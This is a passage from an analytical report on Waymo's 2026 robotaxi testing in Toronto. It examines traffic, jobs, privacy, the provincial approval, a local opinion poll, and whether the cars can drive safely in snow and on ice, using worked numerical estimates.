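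Uber expects human drivers to be around for years. Laura Miller, Uber Canada's head of policy and communications, told Casaletto that the future would be "hybrid", with human drivers and automated vehicles working side by side. Uber has partnerships with more than 30 self-driving companies, including Toronto's Waabi, so it stands to make money from either kind of ride. Its forecast is probably right, but it should not reassure drivers much, because a city with 50,000 robotaxis and 500 human drivers would still be hybrid.

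Chow therefore had good reason to expect some loss to drivers, though nobody yet knows how large it would be. The cars now in Toronto take no fares from other drivers, and a few people currently work as their drivers.

### Empty miles and traffic

The evidence on traffic is much better, because California makes Waymo report its mileage. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* analyses the company's reports to the state from August 2023, when the commercial service began in San Francisco, to December 2025. Waymo keeps most details confidential, but the public monthly totals show how far its cars drove while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger. The first two categories are empty miles, driven with no passenger in the car.

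Over those 29 months, Waymo's cars made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles. They had a passenger for only 53.6% of that distance. The share was 36% in the first month and rose as the service grew, but it levelled off at 55% to 57% in mid-2025.

Waymo's growth helped in some ways. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8, and by the end of 2025 a car waited about 18 minutes between passengers, compared with an average of nearly 29 minutes over the whole period. But the empty share stayed flat for the last half year even though trips were growing by about 15% a month, so a bigger fleet might not solve the problem in Toronto.

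The petition is right that Waymo's cars travel long distances empty, but the human-driven ride-hailing cars they would compete with have nearly the same problem. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that services such as Uber and Lyft drive more than 40% of their distance without a paying passenger. David Zipper, a transportation writer, told Streetsblog California (2026) that industry insiders had assured him robotaxis would cut empty driving to very low levels, but that "it's pretty clear" this isn't happening.

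Alex Ferworn, a computer scientist at Toronto Metropolitan University, asked CP24 whether robotaxis without passengers "just circle". The California figures suggest that they don't circle constantly. A car that covered all 2.8 empty miles during its 18-minute wait would average about 15 kilometres an hour, which is slow even for city traffic, and it drives some of those miles to reach the next pickup. The cars probably spend part of the wait parked, which saves road space only if they park legally and out of the way.

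The effect on traffic depends mostly on what each Waymo trip replaces. At the end of 2025, an average trip in California covered roughly 5.7 kilometres with a passenger and 4.5 without, so passengers were aboard for about 56% of the distance. The table compares that trip with the alternatives, assuming that human ride-hail drivers have no passenger for 40% of the distance they drive.

| How the passenger would otherwise have travelled | Car distance before | With a robotaxi | Increase |
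|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hail with a human driver | 9.5 km | 10.2 km | 0.7 km |
| Own car | 5.7 km | 10.2 km | 4.5 km |
| Transit, walking or cycling | 0 km | 10.2 km | 10.2 km |

The difference from ordinary ride-hailing is small and could be zero, because 40% is a minimum. The comparison with a private car slightly overstates the robotaxi's disadvantage, because it leaves out any driving in search of parking.

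Suppose that 100 robotaxi trips replace 50 ride-hail trips, 20 trips by private car and 30 by transit, bike or foot. Car traffic would rise from 589 kilometres to 1,020, an increase of 73%. About 70% of the increase would come from the 30 trips previously made without a car. This mix is invented, and Toronto's could be quite different, but the petition's warning about transit deserves more attention than its warning about empty cars. Waymo's cars would complement transit, as the company hopes, only if many people used them to reach a station or to travel where bus service is poor.

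Abdelhalim's data are monthly totals for all of California, so they cannot show whether the empty driving happened on crowded streets at rush hour or at three in the morning. That is a serious limitation for Toronto, because McGrath expects Waymo's cars to work mainly in the congested downtown core, where even a small fleet would be noticeable. He also argues that it makes no difference to congestion whether a car is electric or who is driving it, and he is right, because an empty electric SUV takes up as much road as any other SUV, even though it emits no exhaust.

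He adds that Waymo's cars drive more cautiously than the typical person and that many drivers hate sharing the road with them. He bases this on accounts from other cities. Waymo has been adjusting its software to make the cars drive more assertively, but some of the caution is worth keeping. A car that waits for a pedestrian to finish crossing may delay the driver behind by a few seconds, but the benefit to the pedestrian is presumably worth the delay.

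A few test cars will not measurably affect Toronto's traffic, so the city has time to prepare. McGrath wants it to start soon and to consider caps or charges before Waymo has enough customers to resist them.

### What the cars record and who can get it

Each Waymo car carries 29 cameras, five lidar units and six radar units, according to iPhone in Canada. The car must detect everyone nearby to drive safely, so it inevitably records people who never agreed to be recorded.

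Waymo (2026) says in a privacy policy updated on 25 August that cameras inside the car record video during every trip. The interior microphones record only when a passenger calls support or turns them on. The car uses its exterior microphones to detect sirens, and Waymo says it has safeguards to limit how much speech they pick up.

The company also keeps each customer's trip history, including pickup and drop-off points, and uses it to infer details such as frequent destinations. Most riders need a Google account. A year of trip records could easily reveal where someone works, worships and sees a doctor, though Uber's records would reveal much the same.

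The policy's section for Europe has the clearest statement about people outside the car. It says that the data may include faces and licence plates, and that Waymo doesn't make them public. The section for Canada has no equivalent passage, although people without an account can ask to see, correct or delete their data. The cameras presumably work the same way in both places. Waymo's Toronto page directs people to a separate Ontario privacy notice.

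The policy sets no fixed time limit for keeping video. Waymo promises to keep personal information no longer than "reasonably necessary", and initially decides for itself how long that is. It also says it will not share personal information with Google for Google's own use, except in certain cases, such as when the customer consents. Waymo discloses information to companies that work for it and, when the law requires, to police and governments.

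Waymo's policy largely confirms the petition's concern about foreign access. The company tells Canadians that it may store and use their information outside Canada, where the law may let foreign police and governments obtain it. Keeping the data on Canadian servers would offer limited protection, because American courts can generally order an American company to hand over records it controls in another country. This does not show that American authorities have asked for video from Toronto.

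During the Magna trial, city council asked whether a company could record faces on a public street without consent and send the images to the United States. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) replied that federal privacy law does not prohibit companies from sending data abroad. A company remains responsible for data it sends to another firm for processing, and must use a contract or other means to ensure comparable protection, though a contract cannot override an American court order.

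The commissioner had not investigated Magna and gave only general information, so the letter doesn't settle whether recording faces this way is lawful. The same federal law should apply to Waymo when it collects personal information for its business in Ontario.

The cameras' effect on privacy also depends on the number of cars. Toronto has about 5,600 kilometres of streets. If ten test cars each drove 100 kilometres a day, they would pass an average spot about once every six days. The 500 robotaxis in the earlier example, making 18 trips a day each, would drive about 92,000 kilometres a day. They would pass an average spot about 16 times a day, and far more often downtown. An occasional picture of a person on a sidewalk reveals little, but several a day could show when she leaves home and who visits her, if Waymo kept the video and somebody searched it.

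The province could limit this while the fleet is small. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Magna Automated Vehicle Pilot* (2025), a letter to the city, states that the transportation ministry is responsible for protecting privacy when it approves a trial and should consider what conditions to impose. The ministry could, for instance, require Waymo to blur faces and licence plates in stored video or delete the video after a set number of days.

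## October to December 2026: approval, first sightings and public reaction

On 16 October 2026, Waymo announced that Toronto would be its first Canadian market. It told residents to expect its cars "in the coming days", with people driving them at first. By 3 November, Torontonians had begun to see them. A mid-November poll found that most people in the city accepted tests with a person at the wheel, while about half opposed paid rides without one.

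### What Ontario approved

According to Casaletto, the province approved Waymo for "manual driving and testing", with trained specialists behind the wheel during the initial testing. The approval covers the company's first two stages in a new city, but not driverless testing.

Most of what the public knows about the approval comes from Waymo. The Canadian Press story for CP24 attributed the news to the company rather than the ministry. The province's conditions, such as any limit on the number of cars or the streets they may use, do not seem to be public.

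The first cars are white, all-electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs with sensors on the roof. Vorano wrote that Waymo would use them "initially", which suggests another model will follow. On its Toronto page, Waymo promotes the sixth generation of its driving system, which it says it is building for varied weather, but the Jaguars in its American fleet use the fifth.

If the taxis of 2028 use the newer system, the Jaguars' maps will still be useful. But a good driving record for the Jaguars in Toronto would be weaker evidence that the taxis are safe, because the taxis would have different sensors and software. In the school bus case, a software update alone introduced a serious fault.

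### Who looks after the cars

Waymo's partner in Toronto, Element Fleet Management, manages more than 1.5 million vehicles for other organizations. Element Fleet Management (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Waymo on 15 June, four months before the Toronto announcement. The partnership was to start in San Diego and expand to other markets that the company did not name.

Element agreed to handle charging, coordinate maintenance and keep the cars ready for use, and in Toronto it will also provide customer service. Waymo kept the app and remains responsible for validating the Waymo Driver and for its performance. San Diego's service opened to everyone only two days before the Toronto announcement, so Element had little experience supporting a fully public Waymo service by then.

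This formally separates the upkeep of the cars from the driving, but poor upkeep can affect the driving. If a knock turned a lidar unit by one degree and nobody corrected it, a cyclist 30 metres away would appear about half a metre to one side of her true position. Waymo's software presumably compares the sensors with one another to catch such errors. People still have to clean, repair and realign the sensors, and road salt will make that a bigger job in Toronto than in San Diego.

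It is also unclear who will employ the people at the wheel. The "hundreds of roles" the two companies promised include validation driving, according to McLauchlan's *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto* (2026), so the specialists could work for Waymo, Element or a contractor. Their training and shift lengths will matter a great deal once the software is driving.

Element also mentioned its "capital strength" in June, which may mean it will help pay for Waymo's fleets. But for now, Ontario's pilot program requires the company testing a vehicle to own it, so Element could not buy the test cars and lease them to Waymo.

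### Has the software started driving?

Press accounts date the start of supervised testing to the fall of 2026, except for McGrath's, which dates it to 2027. Waymo's announcement confirms neither date, because it gives dates only for the manual driving and the first rides.

The accounts may be consistent. The Canadian Press wrote that the first phase "includes" mapping and test runs, "starting this fall". If that describes the phase as a whole, the mapping began in October and the test runs could come months later. On 17 November, Wilson (2026) reported in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* that Waymo had begun its "test phase" in October. Wilson was probably also using the term broadly, since Waymo promised manual driving first.

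The time needed for mapping is also uncertain. Ten cars that each covered 100 kilometres a day could drive all of Toronto's roughly 5,600 kilometres of streets, once in each direction, in about 11 days. Mapping takes longer than that because cars have to repeat some streets to reach others, and engineers have to process the recordings and check the map. Waymo could have had a usable map of a few neighbourhoods before Christmas, or it could still be working on the map in the spring.

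Waymo has permission for supervised testing, but neither the company nor the ministry has confirmed that it has begun. Until one of them gives a date, it is safest to describe the cars as driven manually. If McGrath is right, a software mistake could not have affected how a Waymo car moved in Toronto in 2026.

### The first sightings

MobileSyrup reported on 3 November that Torontonians had started seeing the cars and were "already raising safety concerns". The story credits blogTO as the original source, so the two websites' reports are not independent. The story's summary leaves unclear which streets the cars were on or which dangers people had in mind.

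People were most likely driving the cars that week, since Ontario requires a person in the driver's seat at this stage and Waymo had said it would begin with manual driving. If a resident saw a Waymo car make a clumsy turn, it was probably the human driver's mistake.

By early December, there seem to have been no news reports of a collision involving a Waymo car in Toronto, or of a specific complaint about how one was driven. A minor collision could have gone unnoticed, since the ministry does not have to publish the reports it receives. It is not clear whether the province or the city has responded to the concerns people raised after the sightings.

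Even a complete record would be too short to show much about safety. If ten cars each drove 100 kilometres a day from 19 October to 5 December, they would have covered about 47,000 kilometres, or 29,000 miles. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's American comparison, that distance would produce an average of 0.11 injury crashes, with about a 90% chance of none. If people did all of the driving, the record would also provide no evidence about how well the software drives.

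### Which worries apply to which cars

The more detailed worries on record come from campaigners, journalists and politicians. Many are about a service that does not exist yet. The table shows which worries apply when a person drives, when the software drives with a specialist ready to take over, and when nobody is in the driver's seat.

| Worry | Who raised it | Person driving | Supervised testing | No driver |
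|---|---|---|---|---|
| American access to Canadians' data | Khasir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passing stopped school buses | Khasir | No more than for other drivers | Yes, if the specialist fails to act | Yes |
| Struggling in heavy traffic and bad weather | Sceptics cited by the Canadian Press | No | Yes, if the specialist fails to act | Yes |
| Caution that irritates other drivers | McGrath | Not from the software | Yes | Yes |
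| More traffic, including empty cars | Khasir and McGrath | Barely | Barely | Yes, with a large fleet |
| Drivers losing work | Khasir and Mayor Olivia Chow | No | No | Yes, once rides are for sale |
| Transit losing riders | Khasir | No | No | Yes, once rides are for sale |

The concern about data is the only one that applies in full when a person is driving. Khasir's petition ties it to data sharing between American police and technology companies. The risk grows with the size of the fleet.

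The petition also mentions reports of Waymo cars "zooming past school buses". In the best-documented American cases, the car stopped for the bus and then moved off again. A car that pulls away at 1.5 metres per second squared travels about 1.7 metres in the first second and a half, and an attentive specialist who reacted in that time could stop it within roughly another half metre. A car that approached a bus at full speed and never slowed would be much harder to stop in time, because the specialist would first have to realize that the software was not going to brake.

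The Canadian Press did not name the sceptics who doubt that self-driving vehicles can handle heavy traffic and bad weather, or describe their evidence. Zeeshan Qadri, the industry association president who welcomed Waymo's arrival, told Vorano that "three or four years ago, there would have been a concern" about how the vehicles would perform. He seems too quick to treat that concern as past. Waymo's cars were still driving into flood water and closed freeway lanes in 2026, and the company had not fully solved either problem when it came to Toronto.

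McGrath expects trouble from cars that drive too carefully, which is almost the opposite of the petition's complaint. Both can be right, because a car that hesitates at ordinary intersections can still misread an unusual situation. The caution would begin with supervised testing, when the software controls the car's speed and chooses gaps in traffic. A specialist would have little reason to intervene, because a slow turn is annoying but seldom dangerous. Other drivers may therefore notice the caution well before the public can ride in a Waymo car.

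McGrath's comments on traffic were about a later stage, with "at minimum, scores" of vehicles and empty cars obstructing traffic in new ways. The worries about jobs and transit depend on Waymo selling rides, so even a driverless test fleet would not take fares from taxi drivers or the subway.

Several of the answers in the table change when supervised testing begins, so Waymo and the province could help residents by announcing the date.

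### What the Liaison poll found

Liaison Strategies, a polling firm, surveyed 1,000 Toronto residents on 14 and 15 November. Its automated system called random landline and cellphone numbers and recorded people's answers. The firm weighted the results by age, gender and region using the 2021 census. Wilson reported the findings two days later.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Letting Waymo test with a human driver | 64% support |
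| Allowing paid rides with no human driver | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Strength of feeling about paid driverless rides | 13% strongly support, 30% strongly oppose |
| Effect of driverless cars on people walking or cycling | 45% expect more danger, 19% expect safer streets |
| Choice when both rides cost $20 and arrive together | 71% car with a driver, 15% Waymo |
| Choice when Waymo is $5 cheaper | Nearly 60% car with a driver, 27% Waymo |
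| Support for paid driverless rides by age | 47% at 18 to 34, 22% at 65 and over |

Liaison also asked what should happen next. 35% wanted to keep testing with a driver and offer no public driverless rides, 30% wanted to try driverless rides in selected areas, 18% wanted to end testing, and 11% wanted an ongoing paid service.

The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, so a clear majority supports testing with a driver. The 51% who oppose paid driverless rides could be slightly more or less than half of the city, but they clearly outnumber the supporters. The order of the two most popular next steps, at 35% and 30%, is less certain. The margin of error is larger for the difference between two answers, and here it is about 5 points, the same size as the gap.

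People with strong opinions account for most of the gap between support for and opposition to paid driverless rides. Strong opponents outnumber strong supporters by more than two to one, while about 23% of people mildly support the rides and 21% mildly oppose them. Politicians may hear far more from opponents than the overall figures suggest, and Waymo's best chance of gaining support is probably among people who don't feel strongly.

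David Valentin, Liaison's principal, said that support falls short of a majority even among the youngest adults. That is true of the sample, but the margin of error is larger for a single age group. If 300 of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, the margin for that group would be nearly 6 points, and true support could be slightly over half. The 25-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

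### What the poll cannot show

Support fell from 64% for testing with a driver to 36% for a commercial service without one. Part of the drop may come from people who trust the technology but object to an American company taking work from local drivers. Wilson paraphrases the questions, so it is hard to tell whether Liaison told people that paid rides were planned for 2028. Some may have imagined driverless taxis arriving that winter.

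The questions about price come closer to isolating the effect of having a driver, because the two rides cost the same and arrive at the same time. Seven in ten people still chose the car with a driver. They could have done so out of fear, sympathy for drivers, a need for help with luggage or habit, and the poll results don't show which.

People also don't always act as they predict, and some of the respondents probably rarely take taxis or ride-hail, so the 15% who chose Waymo at equal prices is not a forecast of its market share. Still, a company can do well with a minority of the market. If Waymo won 15% of ride-hail trips, the drivers who stayed would earn less.

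The answers also depend on the options offered. At most half of the people who did not express support for testing with a driver went on to say that testing should end. Some of the others may have been unsure, or may dislike the tests without wanting the government to stop them. When Liaison offered driverless rides in selected areas as a separate choice, 41% picked that or a full paid service, while 36% supported paid driverless rides when asked directly.

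The 45% who expect more danger for people walking or cycling were asked about driverless cars, so the figure doesn't measure fear of the cars now in Toronto. It also reflects what people believe rather than how the cars behave, and Waymo's American crash data suggest less danger, at least for pedestrians.

Automated calls have an advantage for a subject like this because nobody has to give an opinion to an interviewer who might seem to disapprove. Their serious weakness is that many people hang up. Weighting can correct for too few young people among those who answer, but it can't correct for people who stay on the line because they dislike robotaxis. Suppose 40% of the city opposed paid driverless rides and opponents were twice as likely as everyone else to finish the call. The poll would then show 57% opposed, and the margin of error wouldn't account for this bias. There is no sign that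 this happened, but Wilson's account doesn't give the response rate, which would help readers judge the risk.

The poll may also have found somewhat more opposition because of its timing. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, three days before the calls began, and Canadian media covered the ban. Liaison could test whether the timing mattered by repeating the questions in a few months.

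### A comparison with Los Angeles

Opinion in Los Angeles, where Waymo already sells rides, gives some idea of whether familiarity would help. The University of Southern California's *What Angelenos Think About Driverless Cars and AI's Threat to Hollywood Jobs* (2026) covers a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents conducted from 20 February to 10 May 2026.

Only 9% of respondents rated self-driving vehicles such as Waymo's safe or very safe from accidents and injuries, the lowest rating of any form of transportation in the survey. Uber and Lyft got 12%, a difference that could be due to chance, and private cars got 27%. The low rating for self-driving vehicles therefore seems to partly reflect a low opinion of road safety in Los Angeles generally. The researchers could not tell whether people distrusted the technology or worried about how other drivers would behave around it.

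The survey does not show whether trying the service changes people's opinions. In the past year, 5% of residents had used a self-driving taxi, compared with 28% who had used a service like Uber or Lyft. The self-driving taxi users were more often young and university-educated, and such people may have been more favourable from the start. Nearly everyone else knew Waymo only from reading about it or seeing it in traffic, as people in Toronto do.

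The numbers from the two cities can't be compared directly. The Los Angeles survey asked how safe people feel using each form of transportation, while the Toronto poll asked about the danger to those outside the car. The university also surveyed a standing panel, and 71% of those invited completed the survey, while Liaison cold-called people. The Los Angeles results do suggest that having robotaxis on the streets may not, by itself, do much to win over people who never ride in them.

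They also suggest a reason to prefer a driverless car that is missing from Wilson's report on the Toronto poll. In Los Angeles, 23% of residents rated self-driving vehicles safe or very safe from harassment and crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Nearly all of that difference came from women, 21% of whom gave the self-driving service a good rating, compared with 13% for services with a driver. Men rated the two about the same. A woman travelling home alone at night in Toronto might weigh the absence of a driver differently from someone asked by phone to compare two $20 rides.

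## Winter 2026 to 2027: whether the cars can drive in snow

By early December 2026, Waymo had not publicly shown that its cars can drive safely through a snowy winter without a human driver. In *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, published the day after the company announced its Toronto plans, Hughes (2026) reported that experts think the problems of driving in snow can be solved with more training data and time. Toronto's cars have people in the driver's seat this winter, so the doubt is mostly about the service planned for 2028.

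The Jaguars now in Toronto almost certainly carry the fifth generation of Waymo's system. Waymo hasn't said which generation it uses in Toronto, but when it announced its arrival in Denver, Waymo (2025) wrote that the Jaguars there would have the fifth generation and its Zeekr vans the sixth. Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's product work on weather, told Hawkins (2025), in *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, that the fifth generation can handle cold and light snow, while engineers are designing the sixth for severe winters.

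### Snow in the air and slush on the lenses

Falling snow interferes with lidar because the flakes reflect its laser light. A pulse that hits a flake five metres ahead returns after about 33 nanoseconds, and the sensor records a point where there is no obstacle, which engineers call a false return. The flakes also scatter light that would otherwise have reached a cyclist farther away. This weakens the cyclist's reflection and shortens the lidar's range.

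The software has to remove the false points created by snowflakes without removing real objects. If it leaves too many in, the car could brake for snowflakes and get hit from behind on a slippery street, but removing too many could make it miss a person. Steven Waslander, the University of Toronto roboticist, helped develop a filter in 2018 that deletes isolated points, because points from snowflakes tend to be isolated while those from a solid object usually have close neighbours.

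Distance complicates this, because laser beams spread apart as they travel. Two beams that leave the sensor 0.2 degrees apart land 3.5 centimetres apart on a wall 10 metres away and 35 centimetres apart on a wall 100 metres away. A filter that required each point to have a neighbour within 10 centimetres would keep the points on the near wall and delete those on the far one. Waslander's filter therefore searches a wider area around distant points.

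Radar has less trouble than lidar with falling snow because its waves are thousands of times longer and mostly pass through dry flakes, but it gives a coarser picture. Waymo (2026) reported in February that new algorithms improve the sixth generation's radar in rain and snow, and that changes to the lidar help it "penetrate weather". The company did not say how large either improvement is.

Waslander also leads WinTOR, a University of Toronto program on automated driving in snow, ice and severe weather. It supports six faculty members and 30 researchers, according to Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*. The program is independent of Waymo but has ties to the industry. The university's aerospace institute, UTIAS, lists General Motors Canada and LG Electronics among the program's corporate partners.

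Two of the program's other leaders, Timothy Barfoot and Angela Schoellig, worked on a 2022 study that tested the assumption that radar works better than lidar in bad weather. The team drove the same route in the Toronto area in different seasons and compared how accurately each sensor could place the car on a map. Lidar was more accurate even in a snowstorm, which the researchers had not expected. The result is encouraging for Waymo's method of locating its cars, but it doesn't show how well lidar detects a pedestrian in the same storm.

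Slush and road salt can stick to sensor housings and "blind or degrade performance", as Frances Zhu, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines, put it in an interview quoted by Metzger in *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* Waymo heats and cleans the sensors automatically. Hawkins describes tiny wipers on the rooftop lidar and stronger heaters. Waymo (2024) also wrote that it gives its sensors more range than they need in good weather so that they can lose some in bad weather.

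The sixth generation has less than half as many cameras as the fifth, so there are fewer to keep clean, but each one presumably covers more of the view, so a blocked camera could matter more. Waymo says lidar and radar provide backup when a camera has a poor view. Those sensors can still detect a truck, but they can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. A car with a blocked forward camera would have to get the light's colour from another camera or stop.

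Extreme cold can also limit self-driving cars. May Mobility, another self-driving company, runs vans in a Minneapolis suburb, and their sensors are not rated for use below 0°F (about −18°C), according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026). People drive the vans on colder days. Toronto usually has a few nights that cold each winter. Waymo's recent accounts of its winter equipment do not include a minimum temperature.

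### Hidden lines and snowbanks

Snow also hides lane lines, stop lines and curbs. Waymo's cars depend less on seeing painted lines than ordinary lane-keeping systems do, because their map already includes them. Zhu said that self-driving cars must rely on maps and surrounding vehicles when snow covers the markings.

After a heavy snowfall, drivers on a street with two lanes in each direction often follow one set of tracks that straddles the painted line. A robotaxi that kept to its mapped lane might drive into deep snow or squeeze in beside drivers who think there is only one lane. The software has to recognize when to follow the other drivers instead of the map.

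Partly covered signs cause a similar problem. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, told Hawkins that a person who sees a third of a stop sign knows what it is, but software can have trouble if its training didn't include partly covered signs. The map should help with permanent signs but much less with temporary construction signs, and Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones even without snow.

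Snowbanks change the shape of a street. Mark Schmelzle, an engineer at May Mobility, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that a snowbank's edges change during the year, unlike a building's. A snowbank can cover the low features a car uses to find its position, narrow the lane, and hide a child waiting to cross. When Schmelzle takes over from the software, it is usually because the van's exact position is uncertain.

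Eran Ofir, who runs Imagry, thinks this is a general weakness of cars that rely on maps. Imagry sells self-driving software that doesn't use maps, so he has an interest in the argument. He also told Smart Cities Dive that comparing data from several kinds of sensor can slow a car's reactions. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, sees more benefit in using several kinds, because at least one should work in any weather. Bauchwitz is probably right about detecting obstacles, but one working sensor may not be enough to drive safely. For example, radar alone could detect a parked car without showing where a snow-covered bike lane begins.

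After a run of storms left more than 50 centimetres of snow on Toronto in February 2025, the city spent weeks hauling it away. Cars parked beside snowbanks stick out farther into the street and can block streetcars. A robotaxi picking someone up on a streetcar route could block them too, since its mapped stopping place might be under a metre of snow. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told Metzger in March 2026 that the company was still working on where to stop around snowbanks, how to charge cars in freezing weather, and how to plan around road maintenance and closures.

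### Stopping on ice

A car's stopping distance consists of the distance it travels before the brakes act and the distance it travels while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the tires grip. At 40 kilometres an hour, v is 11.1 metres per second. The table uses an assumed reaction time of one second and plausible values of μ, though actual values vary with the tires and the temperature.

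| Surface | Assumed grip (μ) | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.7 | 11 m | 9 m | 20 m |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 11 m | 25 m | 36 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 11 m | 63 m | 74 m |

The car could stop within the same 20 metres on ice only if it had already slowed to about 19 kilometres an hour when a hazard appeared.

Quick reactions are also much less of an advantage on ice. If the software reacted in 0.2 seconds instead of one, it would shorten the stop on a dry road from 20 metres to about 11, but on ice only from 74 metres to 65. Safety on ice therefore depends mainly on choosing a low speed in advance, and Waymo's good record on dry American streets is little evidence of how well its software does that.

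Turning gets harder too. In the earlier left-turn example off College Street, the car needed about 4.5 seconds to clear the bike lane, and a cyclist arrived after 5.4. With a grip of 0.1, even an all-wheel-drive car can't accelerate faster than about one metre per second squared, so the crossing would take at least 5.5 seconds and the car would still be in the bike lane when the cyclist arrived.

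To choose a safe speed, the system has to estimate how well the tires can grip the road. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says the software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that it slows down and adjusts acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Waymo did not explain how it measures traction. One common method is to compare how fast the wheels turn with how fast the car is moving, but that works only once the tires are on the slippery surface.

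The car has to judge the road ahead by its appearance, and Zhu called black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Chen told Hawkins that Waymo's system could already handle black ice, citing a spell of freezing weather in Austin. Both could be right if the cars slow down whenever ice is likely, even if they can't see it. That would be sensible, but Chen gave no figures showing how well it works.

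Waymo's cars also share the locations of slippery patches they encounter with the rest of the fleet in the same city. These warnings are more useful with a larger fleet, because cars pass each spot more often. The imagined fleet of 500 robotaxis would pass an average spot in Toronto about once every hour and a half. Ten test cars, each driving about half as far in a day as a robotaxi, would pass it about once every six days. Meltwater can freeze less than an hour after sunset, so even the larger fleet would often reach new ice without a warning.

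### Taking the cars off the road

Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Smart Cities Dive in 2025 that the company would pause operations if snowfall was beyond what its technology could handle. The company's California filing already rules out driverless operation when there is widespread buildup of snow or ice on the road.

On 23 November 2026, Waymo announced a pause in the San Francisco Bay Area because of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping early avoids the problem Waymo had with floods, when forecasts and maps did not keep its cars from driving into water.

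An unexpected squall could still catch hundreds of cars on the road with passengers inside. Waymo designs its vehicles to come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. A car stopped at the curb during a Toronto snowstorm may be in the way of a plow. When the city declares a major snowstorm, it bans parking on designated snow routes, which include many streets with streetcars. Waymo would need somewhere else to put its cars, and a way to move them if the software could no longer drive.

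Taking the cars off the road often because of snow would be safe but would make the service less useful. It would also send all of Waymo's customers to human drivers on the days when those drivers are busiest. If robotaxis had already pushed some drivers out of the business, people could find it harder to get a ride in a snowstorm than they do now.

Withdrawing the cars in snow can also make Waymo's crash figures look slightly better than they should. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles on clear roads and eight in snow, and did 5% of their driving in snow, their average would be 4.2. A fleet that drove only on clear roads and crashed as often as people do there would appear about 5% safer. This effect is small compared with the 82% reduction Waymo reports, but a fair comparison for Toronto would still exclude human driving during the hours when Waymo's cars were parked.

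### Waymo's record in snow

Waymo (2017) described winter testing in Michigan of a minivan with its fourth-generation system. By October 2025, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

That is useful for training but is almost no help in estimating crash rates. At the human rate in Waymo's own comparison, drivers would average about 0.2 injury crashes over 50,000 miles. Even if people crashed twice as often in snow, a fleet that drove no better than they do would probably cover that distance without an injury crash. Chen acknowledged that snow often makes up less than 5% of the company's data, and the rarer conditions sometimes only a fraction of a percent. Waymo tries to compensate with simulation and with tests on closed courses, where it can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anybody.

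In July 2025, Waymo product director David Margines told Boston city councillors that the company had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in falling snow or snow on the ground. Four months later, when it sent cars to Minneapolis, Waymo (2025) wrote that it was still validating the sixth generation of its system. It does not seem to have announced since then that this work is finished.

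The following winter was unhelpfully mild in Denver, where about a dozen Waymo cars were mapping the city. Metzger reported that it was Denver's hottest and driest in nearly a century. The tests there had people in the driver's seat, and Waymo relied on data from snowier cities, according to Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*.

In March 2026 Waymo released videos of its cars driving in wintry conditions in six cities, including Detroit, New York and Denver. PhillyVoice reported that the Philadelphia video shows a car on a lightly dusted street that a plow had just cleared, and that the cars faced tougher conditions in some of the other cities. The software had been driving in Philadelphia since December with a person at the wheel. The videos show that the system can sometimes drive in snow, but they can't show how often a person had to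 take over, because Waymo chose which ones to release.

Denver is now the most important place to watch. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 dozens of Waymo's sixth-generation Ojai vans were carrying employees there, often with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reports that rides opened to selected customers on 1 September. The employee rides had started only that summer, so the driverless vans had not been through a Denver winter when public rides began.

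Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) supports the company's safety claims with the 94% reduction in serious crashes, a figure from five urban areas that get little snow. TNW puts Denver's average snowfall at about 56 inches (142 centimetres) a year, or 47 inches by the 30-year normal at its airport, compared with under five inches in Nashville, previously the coldest city with Waymo rides. Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in Denver's snow.

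Toronto gets somewhat over a metre of snow a year, an amount similar to Denver's. But Denver's snow often melts within days in the mountain sun, while Toronto's can stay frozen at the side of the road for weeks. If Waymo's cars drive well through a Denver winter, that would be better evidence that they can handle falling snow than that they can handle old snowbanks.

Waymo does not appear to have published a crash rate for snow, a takeover rate or a count of how often it has suspended service because of snow. May Mobility has been a little more open about its limits. Its vans near Minneapolis drove themselves about 60% of the time in late 2025, and people did all the driving in a snowstorm on 9 December.

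### What a winter in Toronto can show

Even if people do all the driving this winter, the Jaguars can record how fast slush covers each sensor, which streets the plows leave until last, and how far snowbanks push parked cars towards the streetcar tracks. Waymo's engineers can then run the software on the recordings and compare its choices with what the driver did.

Testing the software on recorded drives has limits, because a recording shows only what happened when a person drove. If the software would have braked two seconds earlier than the person did on an icy hill, the recording doesn't show whether the car would have stopped or slid, or what the driver behind would have done. Simulation can estimate this, but the estimate is only as good as its model of the ice.

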